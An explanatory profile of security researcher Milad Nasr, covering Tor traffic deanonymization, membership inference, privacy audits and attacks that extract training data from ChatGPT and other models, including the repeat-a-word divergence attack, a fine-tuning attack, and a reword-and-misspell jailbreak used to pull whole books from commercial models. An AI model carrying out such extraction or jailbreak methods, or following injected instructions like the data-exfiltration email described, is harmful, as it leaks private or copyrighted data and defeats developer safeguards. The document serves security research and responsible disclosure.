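# Milad Nasr on extracting training data and testing the defenses of language models

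## Milad Nasr's career and the ideas behind his work

Milad Nasr is a computer security researcher at OpenAI who studies how machine-learning models leak their training data and how attackers get around the models' defenses. In 2023 he and his colleagues found that ChatGPT would print passages of its training data when a user asked it to repeat one word forever, a result they explained for general readers in *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defenses for language models. Most of the defenses' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

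Nasr studied computer engineering at Isfahan University of Technology in Iran from 2011 to 2015, and worked there in a game theory and mechanism design laboratory. In fall 2015 he moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst. His homepage from those years lists him in the Secure, Private Internet group under Amir Houmansadr, a professor who describes his field as the security and privacy of networks and of AI. Nasr finished a master's degree in fall 2017 and began doctoral study in 2018. His CV lists four internships: the International Computer Science Institute in 2018, Google Brain in summer 2020, Facebook in summer 2021 and Google Research that fall. Google gave him a PhD fellowship in security and privacy in 2019.

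He then worked at Google DeepMind. Most of the team behind the ChatGPT result worked there, 404 Media reported in *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. By October 2025 he was at OpenAI, whose product he had attacked, according to his affiliation on *The Attacker Moves Second*. His work there includes building defenses. He is one of eighteen OpenAI authors on *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find attacks on others and used those attacks to harden GPT-5.6.

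### Early work on network traffic

Nasr's first papers at Amherst dealt with internet censorship, and several of them used the game theory he had learned in Isfahan. A 2016 paper modeled the contest between a censor and the people trying to get around it as a game. A 2019 paper did the same for handing out proxy addresses when some of the people asking for them work for the censor. He also helped build MassBrowser, a system in which volunteers relay traffic for users behind a censor's firewall.

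Nasr came to neural networks through a project on Tor, an anonymity network that had more than two million daily users at the time. Tor sends each connection through a chain of relays so that no single relay sees both the user and the destination. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but the relays do not deliberately disguise the timing and size of packets, because ordinary browsing has to be quick. Someone who watches traffic entering and leaving the network can therefore try to match the two by timing and size, a technique called flow correlation. A correct match links a user to a website.

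Before 2018, the standard tools for this were general-purpose statistics such as rank correlation. They worked poorly because congestion on Tor's relays delays packets irregularly, which obscures their timing pattern. RAPTOR, then the leading method, needed about 100 megabytes of traffic per connection, collected over five minutes, and its designers had tested it on only 50 connections. In *DeepCorr*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) instead trained a neural network to learn how Tor's noise distorts a connection's traffic.

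DeepCorr takes a pair of flows as input, one recorded at the entrance and one at the exit. The researchers stack them into an array of eight rows that hold each flow's packet sizes and the delays between packets, both upstream and downstream. The first layer of the network compares neighboring rows, such as the upstream delays at the entrance with those at the exit. A second layer combines timing with size, and three more layers turn the result into an estimated probability that both recordings belong to the same connection. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, DeepCorr classifies the pair as a match. The researchers visited the 50,000 most popular websites over Tor, recorded only their own traffic, and used half of it for training and half for testing.

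With about 900 packets from each flow, DeepCorr matched 96 percent of flows correctly, while RAPTOR matched 4 percent. With 300 packets and a threshold that allowed one false match per thousand unrelated pairs, DeepCorr found about 80 percent of the true pairs, while the older methods found fewer than 5 percent. It did as well on relays and websites that weren't in its training data. Retraining about once a month kept it accurate, and a model three months out of date still beat the older methods.

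The 96 percent figure comes from a test in which each flow could have only one partner, a condition that Nasr and colleagues call less realistic. The main test compared 25,000 entering flows with 25,000 leaving ones, which makes roughly 620 million wrong pairs, so a rate of one false match per thousand would produce some 620,000 false matches alongside about 20,000 true ones. An eavesdropper working at that scale would need longer recordings, a stricter threshold or fewer candidate flows. At the same error rate, lengthening the recordings from 100 packets to 450 raised the share of true pairs found from 62 to 95 percent.

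Two years later, the same three researchers turned from attacking Tor's anonymity to defending it. In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) set out to defeat DeepCorr and two neural networks for website fingerprinting, which is guessing from encrypted traffic which site a person is visiting. They used adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Most research on adversarial examples concerned images, which an attacker can see in full before altering them, but a Tor relay has to alter packets as they pass, without knowing what comes next.

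Their solution was a "blind" perturbation, one that does not depend on the traffic it is applied to. They looked for a single vector v such that f(x + v) differs from f(x) for every flow x in the target set, where f is the classifier. They trained a small neural network to generate such vectors, using sample traffic and, in the main experiments, full knowledge of the classifier. The changes also had to be physically possible. For example, a relay can insert dummy packets, but it cannot reverse the direction of a real one. The researchers added these limits to the training as mathematical constraints.

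Deep Fingerprinting, a classifier, normally identified the right site 92 percent of the time. Adding 500 dummy packets made it misclassify 91.8 percent of cases and used 11 percent more bandwidth. Random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds lowered DeepCorr's rate of true matches from 88 to 78 percent, and optimized delays of the same size lowered it to 68 percent. The drop was much larger at 50 milliseconds, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 in the introduction and from 96 to 40 percent in the results.

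The researchers then asked whether the owner of a classifier could defend it. They adapted three defenses from image classification and designed a fourth, in which they trained the classifier on the output of their attack. The table gives the accuracy of a website-fingerprinting classifier that scored 92 percent when it was not under attack.

| Dummy packets inserted | No defense | Standard adversarial training | Gradient regularization | Region-based classification | Tailored defense |
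|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 84% | 62% | 54% | 84% |
| 100 | 28% | 48% | 23% | 23% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 19% | 2% | 7% | 24% |

Two of the borrowed defenses were mostly no better than having no defense. The tailored defense did best, but the classifier was still wrong three times out of four under the strongest attack. Nasr and colleagues attributed the borrowed defenses' failure to ignoring the constraints specific to network traffic. Before he worked on language models, Nasr had built a neural network for attacking anonymity, broken it, and seen defenses fail against an attack they were not designed for.

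His interests were already moving from computer networks to machine learning models. In 2018, the same year as DeepCorr, he published a method for training models that reveal less about whose data they learned from. The titles of his invited talks show the same shift, from traffic analysis in 2018 to leakage from deep learning models in 2019 and differential privacy in 2021.

### The concepts his later work relies on

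Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In pre-training, a model reads an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts its parameters to predict the next word or word fragment. The resulting base model will plausibly continue any text, including threats. In the second stage, alignment training, developers use example conversations and human ratings to make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Nasr's best-known studies examine what happens when someone undoes or bypasses the effects of alignment training.

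A language model memorizes a training example when it stores the example and can reproduce it. GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, memorized the contact details of a researcher who had put them on the internet. Researchers commonly measure memorization in two ways. Discoverable memorization is the training text that a model completes when given the text that came before it. For example, a tester might type in the first half of a news article from the training set and get the second half back word for word. This test requires a copy of the training data. Extractable memorization, the subject of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), covers only the training text that someone without the training set can get the model to output, which makes it the better measure of what an outsider could steal.

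A model can also leak private information without repeating its training data. Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of its cancer patients. Anyone who can tell that a neighbor's record was among them has learned the neighbor's diagnosis. Such attacks usually exploit models' tendency to be more confident on examples they were trained on.

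Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on leaks of this sort. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) controls how far one person's data can shift the odds, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε at 0.1 and δ near zero, an outcome that had a 10 percent chance without the hospital patient's record has at most about an 11 percent chance with it. With ε at 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The formula gives only an upper limit. A procedure may leak much less than its ε permits, or more if the programmers made a mistake. In a privacy audit, researchers attack the training procedure, often by membership inference, and use the attack's success to calculate the smallest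 ε the procedure could have. Nasr worked on such audits from his doctoral studies onward.

The remaining two terms describe attacks on a model's behavior. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as research for a spy novel. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read while working for someone else. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives the example of an email with text meant to trick the model into uploading private data to an outside server. Wallace and colleagues use the term more broadly to include messages in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. They call those direct prompt injections and the hidden kind indirect.

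### Coauthors and opinions

Nasr did nearly all of this research with others. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has 23 entries for him from 2021 to 2025, or 19 separate works excluding workshop versions. All 19 have coauthors. Matthew Jagielski coauthored ten, Nicholas Carlini eight and Florian Tramèr seven.

Nasr's work with Jagielski was mainly on measuring privacy. In 2023, they and Thomas Steinke wrote a paper on auditing a model's privacy with a single training run, where earlier audits had needed many. Nasr and Carlini were working together by 2021, when they co-wrote *Adversary Instantiation*, a study of how much differentially private training leaks in practice. Nasr also worked with Carlini and Tramèr on membership inference, automated ways of finding jailbreaks, and a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can break published defenses on their own. Nasr, Jagielski,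 Carlini and Tramèr all co-wrote the ChatGPT extraction paper and a 2024 paper on stealing part of a commercial model through its public interface.

The group no longer shares an employer. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, as Simon Willison noted in *Career Update*. Christopher Choquette-Choo, who worked with Nasr on as many of the 19 works as Carlini did, moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, according to his profile at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Tramèr is at ETH Zürich. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore has authors at three competing AI companies and at universities, so it is harder to read as one company's case against another's products.

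Nasr's own opinions are difficult to separate from those of his coauthors because they write as "we", both in their papers and in their post about ChatGPT. The post singles him out only once, to say that "Milad" noticed the model's odd response to a repeated word in July 2023 while working on attacks for an unrelated paper. The closest thing to a personal statement is the description of the projects he supervises at MATS. It lists two aims, to understand the dangerous capabilities of models, especially in computer security, and to find better ways of evaluating how safe and robust they are.

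## Experiments on models the researchers trained

When researchers train a model themselves, they know exactly which examples they used. They can check every guess an attacker makes about the training data, plant test examples of their own, and retrain the model with one record missing. Outsiders can do none of this with ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not publish its training set. But some of the methods below require hundreds of copies of a model, so most of the experiments used small classifiers of images or customer records.

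### Membership inference

The training method that Nasr published in 2018 was a defense against membership inference. An attacker can train a second neural network to spot the extra confidence that a classifier shows on its training records. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, built such an attacker into the training process. Their classifier f and attacker h play a game, much like the censors and proxy users in Nasr's earlier papers:

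min_f [ L_D(f) + λ · max_h G_{f,D,D′}(h) ].

L_D(f) is the classifier's average error on its training set D. G is the attacker's gain, which rises when h gives high membership probabilities to records in D and low ones to records in D′, a reference set from outside the training data. The number λ weights privacy against accuracy. Training alternates between h, which learns to attack the current f, and f, which adjusts to reduce both its own error and the attacker's gain.

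The defense seemed to work almost perfectly. On a dataset of shopping records, the attacker's accuracy fell from 67.6 to 51.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The classifier's accuracy on new records fell from 80.1 to 76.5 percent. On hospital records, the attacker's accuracy fell from 63 to 51 percent. Nasr and colleagues argued that no adversary could do better than the attack their classifier was trained to resist. That is true only if this attacker, h, is the best possible one, and in the experiments h was one particular neural network.

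Two years later, Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, got better results with a simpler attack. It compared the classifier's confidence in its answer with a threshold chosen separately for each class. The attack was right 59.5 percent of the time on the defended shopping model and 58.6 percent on the defended hospital model. The same kind of attack scored about 67 percent on the undefended models, so the defense helped, but ending the training early gave about as much protection with a similar loss of accuracy. Nasr later found that other people's defenses had also been tested against attackers that were too weak.

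The 2018 defense assumed a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, studied a white-box attacker, who also has the model's parameters. They first tried using the outputs of the model's inner layers, but this worked no better than a black-box attack, so they turned to gradients. A record's gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would fit the model more closely to that record. Training repeatedly makes such changes, which pushes the gradients of training records toward zero. Even a model that predicts new records well may have noticeably different gradients for the records it was trained on.

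The attack network processes the gradients from each layer separately, then combines them with the model's outputs and error to estimate the probability that an example was in the training data. Nasr and colleagues tested it on a public image classifier that others had trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset. The white-box attack was right 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for a black-box attack.

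They also attacked federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a central server and keeping their data to themselves. A participant who only watched the combined updates could identify the others' training records with 72.2 percent accuracy. The server, which sees each party's updates, reached 79.2 percent. An active attacker can also change the shared model so that it performs worse on a target record. If another participant holds that record, their next round of training sharply corrects the change. Active attacks raised the participant's accuracy to 76.7 percent and the server's to 82.1 percent, or 87.3 percent if the server isolated its victim from the other participants.

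Song and Mittal's thresholds also made white-box access look less valuable. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, their black-box attack scored 73.7 percent and the gradient attack scored 74.3. The gap was also under a point on hospital records, but about six points on shopping records. Their comparison used finished models, so it does not cast doubt on the federated attacks, which use updates from many rounds of training.

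All of these figures are averages, and Carlini, Chien, Nasr and three others argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that averages are the wrong measure. They imagined one attack that identifies 0.1 percent of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 percent of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a danger to anyone. They proposed judging an attack by its true-positive rate, the share of members it identifies, when its false-positive rate, the share of nonmembers it wrongly labels as members, is very low. An attack based on a single error threshold had 60 percent average accuracy on their image classifier, but its most confident 1 percent of predictions were right 48 percent of the time.

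A single threshold fails because some examples are easy. A model may do well on an ordinary picture of a truck whether or not it trained on it. The team's Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, therefore works out what to expect for each example:

1. Train many "shadow" models that imitate the target, each on a random half of the available data. Any given example is then in the training set of half the shadow models and missing from the other half.
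2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the example's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the example and another to the models that did not.
4. Make the same measurement on the target model. Divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second, and declare the example a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold set to keep false positives rare.

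With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA found 8.4 percent of the members in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, while the best earlier attack found 2.2 percent. On CIFAR-100, LiRA found 27.6 percent and the best earlier attack found 7.4 percent. The improvement was much smaller on text, where LiRA found 1.4 percent of the members in a set of Wikipedia sentences and the best earlier attack found 1.1 percent. Researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at extremely low false-positive rates, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

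For years, nobody knew how well LiRA would work on large language models, because training even one shadow model was too expensive. Researchers used cheaper attacks, and some reported high success rates. But many of those tests used text published after a model's training cutoff as the nonmembers, so an attack could succeed by telling new text from old. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), including Nasr, answered this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models resembling GPT-2 on web text, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

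LiRA beat guessing, but not by much. The researchers measured its success by AUC, the chance that it would rank a random member above a random nonmember, which is 0.5 for guessing. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack's highest AUC was 0.699. Its AUC on the billion-parameter model was 0.553. Doubling the number of shadow models from 128 to 256 improved the result by only 0.2 percent, so adding more would not have helped much. The attack worked better when a model was trained on the same data repeatedly. On one model, its AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

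AUC is the kind of average that Carlini and colleagues had criticized, so a low score does not rule out a few confident identifications. However, many of LiRA's classifications of individual passages were close to random and could change depending on how the training data was shuffled. The study also found no correlation between how exposed a passage was to membership inference and how easy it was to extract. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data, but an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of them.

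### Privacy audits

Nasr's privacy audits mostly concern DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Ordinary training updates the model using the average of the gradients from a small batch of examples. DP-SGD limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that no single example can have much detectable effect. A proof then gives an upper limit on ε.

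An attack supplies a lower limit. Let D be a dataset that contains a certain record and D′ the same dataset without it. The attacker examines the result of training and answers "in" or "out". Let S be the set of all results that lead the attacker to answer "in". If the trainer used D, that answer is correct, so Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true-positive rate, TPR. If the trainer used D′, the answer is wrong, so Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, FPR. The definition of differential privacy becomes

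TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ,

and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 20 percent and an FPR of 0.1 percent, with δ at 0.00001. The fraction is (0.2 − 0.00001)/0.001, or about 200, and its natural logarithm, the lower bound on ε, is about 5.3. If the developers had promised an ε of 4, their proof or their code would contain a mistake.

That calculation treats the two rates as exact, but auditors have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Song and colleagues usually ran 1,000 trials per experiment. Against an image classifier with a proven ε of 4, their weakest attack had a TPR of 1.7 percent and an FPR of 0.2 percent. The formula gives an ε of about 2.1 for those rates, but after allowing for sampling error, the researchers could show only that ε was at least 0.31. Even an attacker who was right in all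 1,000 trials could not have established a lower bound above 5.60.

The 0.31 is a lower bound on how much the classifier leaked. An audit can prove that a training procedure leaks at least a certain amount, but not that it doesn't leak, because a better attack might reveal more. Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers with increasing powers and showed how much the measured leakage depends on the attacker.

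| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| API access | The final model's outputs | Nothing; the extra record is random |
| Static poisoning | The final model | One record, designed to stand out |
| Intermediate poisoning | The model after every training step | One record, designed to stand out |
| Adaptive poisoning | The model after every training step | One record, which can change during training |
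| Gradient attack | The model after every training step | One gradient, inserted directly |
| Dataset attack | The model after every training step | One gradient and the whole dataset |

The dataset attack reached the limit set by the proof, so no proof can establish a lower ε for DP-SGD unless it assumes a weaker attacker. The more realistic attacks fell well short of the limit. A company that reveals only its finished model may therefore have more privacy than it can prove, but the failure of a few attacks doesn't guarantee that it does.

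The dataset attack required thousands of training runs and an unrealistic dataset, empty except for the one record in question. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, removed both requirements by using what they knew about DP-SGD's noise. At each training step, they calculated one update with a planted gradient, called a canary, and one without it. They measured how closely each noisy update lined up with the canary. After rescaling, the measurements form two bell curves, centered on 0 and 1, whose overlap shows how well the noise hides the canary.

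Earlier audits depended on observing the rare outcomes that reveal the most about a record. An auditor who knows the shape of the curves can use the common outcomes to calculate how often the rare ones occur. In one test, this approach got close to the theoretical ε with 1,000 observations, while the older method needed 100 million. Because every training step provides observations, two training runs were enough, and the method worked on ordinary datasets. It also exposed bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed. The attacker still has to see every update, which is realistic in federated learning but not for most users of a finished model.

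*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) further reduced the computation needed by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once, and ranks the canaries by how strongly the model's outputs suggest it was trained on them. The auditor then guesses that the highest-ranked canaries were in the training set and the lowest-ranked were not, and may make no guess about the rest. Others had already tried testing several examples in one run, but Steinke and colleagues supplied the missing proof that the arithmetic is valid even though all the guesses depend on the same model.

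The odds that a given canary is in the training set start out even. If δ is zero, differential privacy allows the trained model to shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Suppose an auditor includes or excludes 1,000 canaries at random and guesses 900 of them correctly. Setting e^ε/(e^ε + 1) equal to 0.9 gives e^ε = 9, so ε is near ln 9, or 2.2. Some of the 900 may be lucky guesses, so the paper's simplest correction, at 95 percent confidence, subtracts about 39 correct guesses, which lowers the bound on ε to about 1.8.

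Their audit of a real image classifier also gave 1.8, against a proven limit of 4, and the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5 percent. That auditor could see every intermediate model. One-run audits that use only the final model give much smaller bounds and may understate the risk, as *UniAud* (2025) points out.

Outsiders usually see only the final model, and proofs are weakest in this case. The standard proof adds up the leakage from every training step, as if the attacker had seen them all. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) proposed an estimate for an attacker who sees only the final model. They calculate the leakage as if the model were linear, so that a record moves the parameters in the same direction whatever their current values, and the attacker sees only the sum of these changes and the noise. The estimate predicted the results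 of audits on both image and language tasks, and existing attacks did not reveal more leakage than it allowed for. It gives developers a plausible figure between the minimum leakage shown by an audit and the maximum allowed by a proof. The researchers also constructed artificial cases that leaked more than the estimate, so it can't replace a proof.

### Other ways of limiting leakage

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation gives only limited privacy. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" and never sees the teacher's training data, so some developers hope it will protect private data. The attacks in the paper could identify the teacher's training records even without querying the target model on them, by querying it on other inputs where those records had strongly influenced its responses.

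Developers can also leave training unchanged and add privacy protection when the system answers a question. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, introduced the first framework for auditing such systems and applied it to four algorithms. The algorithms that were easiest to corrupt with planted data leaked much more than the others. Attackers learned much less when they could not choose the questions.

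Private training can also use public data, the subject of *Effectively Using Public Data in Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2023), which Nasr coauthored. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) explains that developers can pre-train a model or tune its settings on public data without using up any of the leakage that their chosen ε allows. But people sometimes post data without its owner's consent. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) also warns that common benchmarks may exaggerate the benefit of public data, because the benchmarks resemble internet material more than the sensitive records that need protecting.

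## Extracting data from deployed models

Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the training data secret. An outsider who suspects a leak has to get training text out of the model and then show that it is training text. Nasr and colleagues worked on both problems in the first version of *Scalable Extraction*, released in November 2023. They started with open models, whose developers publish the training data, because they could check every match.

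### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Before 2023, tests of discoverable memorization, which prompted models with real training text, found that many models had memorized about 1 percent of their data. The leading attack for measuring extractable memorization, which did not use the training data, had recovered only about 600 examples from GPT-2, or 0.00001 percent of its training set. The gap may have arisen because outsiders' prompts worked much less well, or because attackers were already getting plenty of training text but could not recognize it, since the GPT-2 team had to confirm its examples by searching Google by hand.

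Nasr and colleagues reran the GPT-2 attack with an automatic check for memorized text. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of one) and collected a billion tokens of output from each. They searched the training data for this output using a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in a text that makes any phrase quick to find. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, matched exactly. To see how long a coincidental match could be, they had checked news articles written after the training data was collected. Apart from quotations, no match was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length.

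The old attack worked far better than anyone had been able to show. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences from its training data. For GPT-Neo 6B, which has six billion parameters, the researchers could also compare the two kinds of memorization, because an earlier team had tested thousands of its training examples for discoverability.

| GPT-Neo 6B training examples | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
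|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Random prompts recovered 1,799 of the 5,010 discoverable examples, or 36 percent, though this took several hundred billion tokens of output. They also recovered 618 examples that the discoverability test had missed. The researchers suspected that the test missed them because it considered only the continuation the model produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. Thirty percent of the examples tested were discoverable, far above the usual 1 percent, so these results are useful for comparing the two methods but not for estimating how much GPT-Neo memorized overall.

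### The attack on ChatGPT

ChatGPT's training data is secret, so Nasr and colleagues needed a substitute for it. They merged four public collections of text for training language models into a nine-terabyte dataset, mostly from the web. They counted a passage of ChatGPT's output as memorized if 50 tokens of it matched the dataset exactly.

This method undercounts because it misses any training text that is not in the nine terabytes and any passage that ChatGPT reproduced with a word changed. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs, they found 150 online, compared with 70 found by the automatic check. Part of the difference is that the manual search also counted nearly exact copies.

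At first ChatGPT seemed to leak almost no training data. When the researchers prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind it, with random snippets, only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to memorized passages. The figure was 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but is not trained for conversation.

The way around this began on July 11, 2023, when Nasr noticed an odd response to a prompt that contained "and then say poem poem poem". The team did not understand it until July 31, when they found that long stretches of the output also appeared in a public training dataset. According to the paper's list of contributions, Nasr discovered the attack, and Nasr and Carlini confirmed that the output was memorized. The two ran the ChatGPT experiments together, and Nasr built the system that generated terabytes of output from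 the other models. Several outsiders noticed the same behavior in early August but did not realize that they were looking at training data.

In the finished attack, the user asks ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. The model prints the word several hundred times and then "diverges", switching to unrelated text. Much of that text is nonsense, but some is copied verbatim from the training data. The memorized share of the output was about 150 times what it was under ordinary prompting, and about three times that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Repeating "company" produced over 164 times as much training data as repeating "know".

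The team spent $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 different passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. Others came from novels, poems, research papers and computer code. The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and found that 16.9 percent contained some that ChatGPT had memorized.

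They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. In the acknowledgments, they thank OpenAI for working with them to reduce the problem. The version of the study they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that the repetition attack no longer works in its original form.

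### Why repetition has this effect

In 2023 the researchers offered only a tentative explanation. During pre-training, developers join many documents together with a special marker between them, and a model learns to ignore everything before the marker. OpenAI prevents users from typing the marker, but Nasr and colleagues suspected that a long repetition has the same effect. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, they found that the internal values for a repeated token came to resemble those for the token that marks the start of a text. The effect depended on the word being a single token. After about 250 repetitions of a single-token word, the probability that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would print it again fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent, but for words of two or three tokens the probability stayed above 99 percent after several thousand repetitions.

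Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out the mechanism in open models from the LLaMA and Mistral families. A language model's attention layers determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. The first attention layer marks the opening token of a text, which causes a few neurons further on to greatly enlarge that token's internal values. Later layers then give the token a large share of their attention, which helps the model write fluently.

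Repeating a word many times makes it hard for the model's first layer to distinguish the last copy from a word at the beginning of a text. Suppose that k tokens of instructions precede n copies of the word. If the layer attended equally to every token, the instructions would receive k/(k + n) of its attention. That share approaches zero as n grows, so the layer's output for the last copy becomes almost the same as if the word stood alone. Yona and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They also showed that the neurons that respond to the opening token respond to the repeated ones, and that switching those neurons off sharply reduced the inflated values. The team caused the same failure with sequences of non-identical tokens, which a filter for repeated words would miss.

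This explains how a model stops following its instructions, but not why ChatGPT then reproduced training data. LLaMA 7B also diverges, yet Nasr and colleagues got no training data from it this way. They speculated that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same text many times. In their tests on other models, it was easier to extract data from those trained with more passes over their data.

### Alignment hides memorization

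Nasr and colleagues then tested whether alignment training had removed any of the memorized text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5 percent of them exactly, although it must have memorized all 1,000 because it had already printed them. The less heavily aligned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75 percent of the same passages.

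The 75 percent figure is strong evidence that the passages came from pre-training and survived whatever OpenAI did to the two models afterward. It does not estimate how much of its training data either model memorized, because the researchers chose passages they knew ChatGPT could produce. A developer who ran the standard test on ChatGPT would have missed more than 90 percent of these passages.

Refusals only partly explain ChatGPT's low score. Its software places each prompt inside a conversation, so the model begins a reply where a base model would continue the user's text. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues suggested that alignment training and the chat format were both responsible.

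That version added a second attack, which undoes both. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models by training a copy further on their own examples. The researchers used this service to turn ChatGPT back into a model that continues whatever text it is given. The strongest form of the attack extracted training data in more than 23 percent of attempts. With random snippets as prompts, the fine-tuned model produced memorized text over 900 times as often as ordinary ChatGPT. The attack could also reconstruct particular documents, such as news articles, whereas the repetition attack gave no control over which text came out. Nasr and colleagues expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to block, because OpenAI would have to change the service significantly.

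The evidence is limited because the repetition attack depended heavily on one model. In 2023 the researchers believed it worked on no other commercial system they had tried. They later got it to work on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but $113 in queries yielded only 23 examples. The paper's 2025 version raised the count for ChatGPT to 27,171 examples, at the same cost of $200.

The attack showed that ChatGPT stores and reproduces text that its developer did not intend it to reproduce, but did not directly demonstrate the leak of a secret. The automatic check confirmed passages by finding them in public datasets, so every passage it confirmed was already public. The personal details were real, but they were also somewhere on the web. Nothing in the method suggests that private documents in the training set would be safer.

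The estimate that ChatGPT would output about a gigabyte of its training data is an extrapolation. Nasr and colleagues used Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method that predicts from the repeats so far how often the next passage will be new. The mark-and-recapture method that ecologists use to count fish would have given too low a figure, because a language model produces some passages much more readily than others. Good-Turing estimation predicted that ChatGPT would output at least 1.5 million training sequences. Nasr and colleagues considered even that far too low, because the method had needed 500 million examples from GPT-Neo 6B to become accurate. The gigabyte figure assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages roughly as GPT-Neo did.

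### Whole books from newer models

Researchers have since extracted much longer texts from newer models. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. A. Feder Cooper had also worked on *Scalable Extraction*. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue verbatim, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not. For those two, the team used a simple jailbreak that randomly rewords and misspells the request until one version works.

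The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The team counted only passages of at least 100 words that were in the right order and nearly verbatim. The cost excludes the jailbreak.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
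| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

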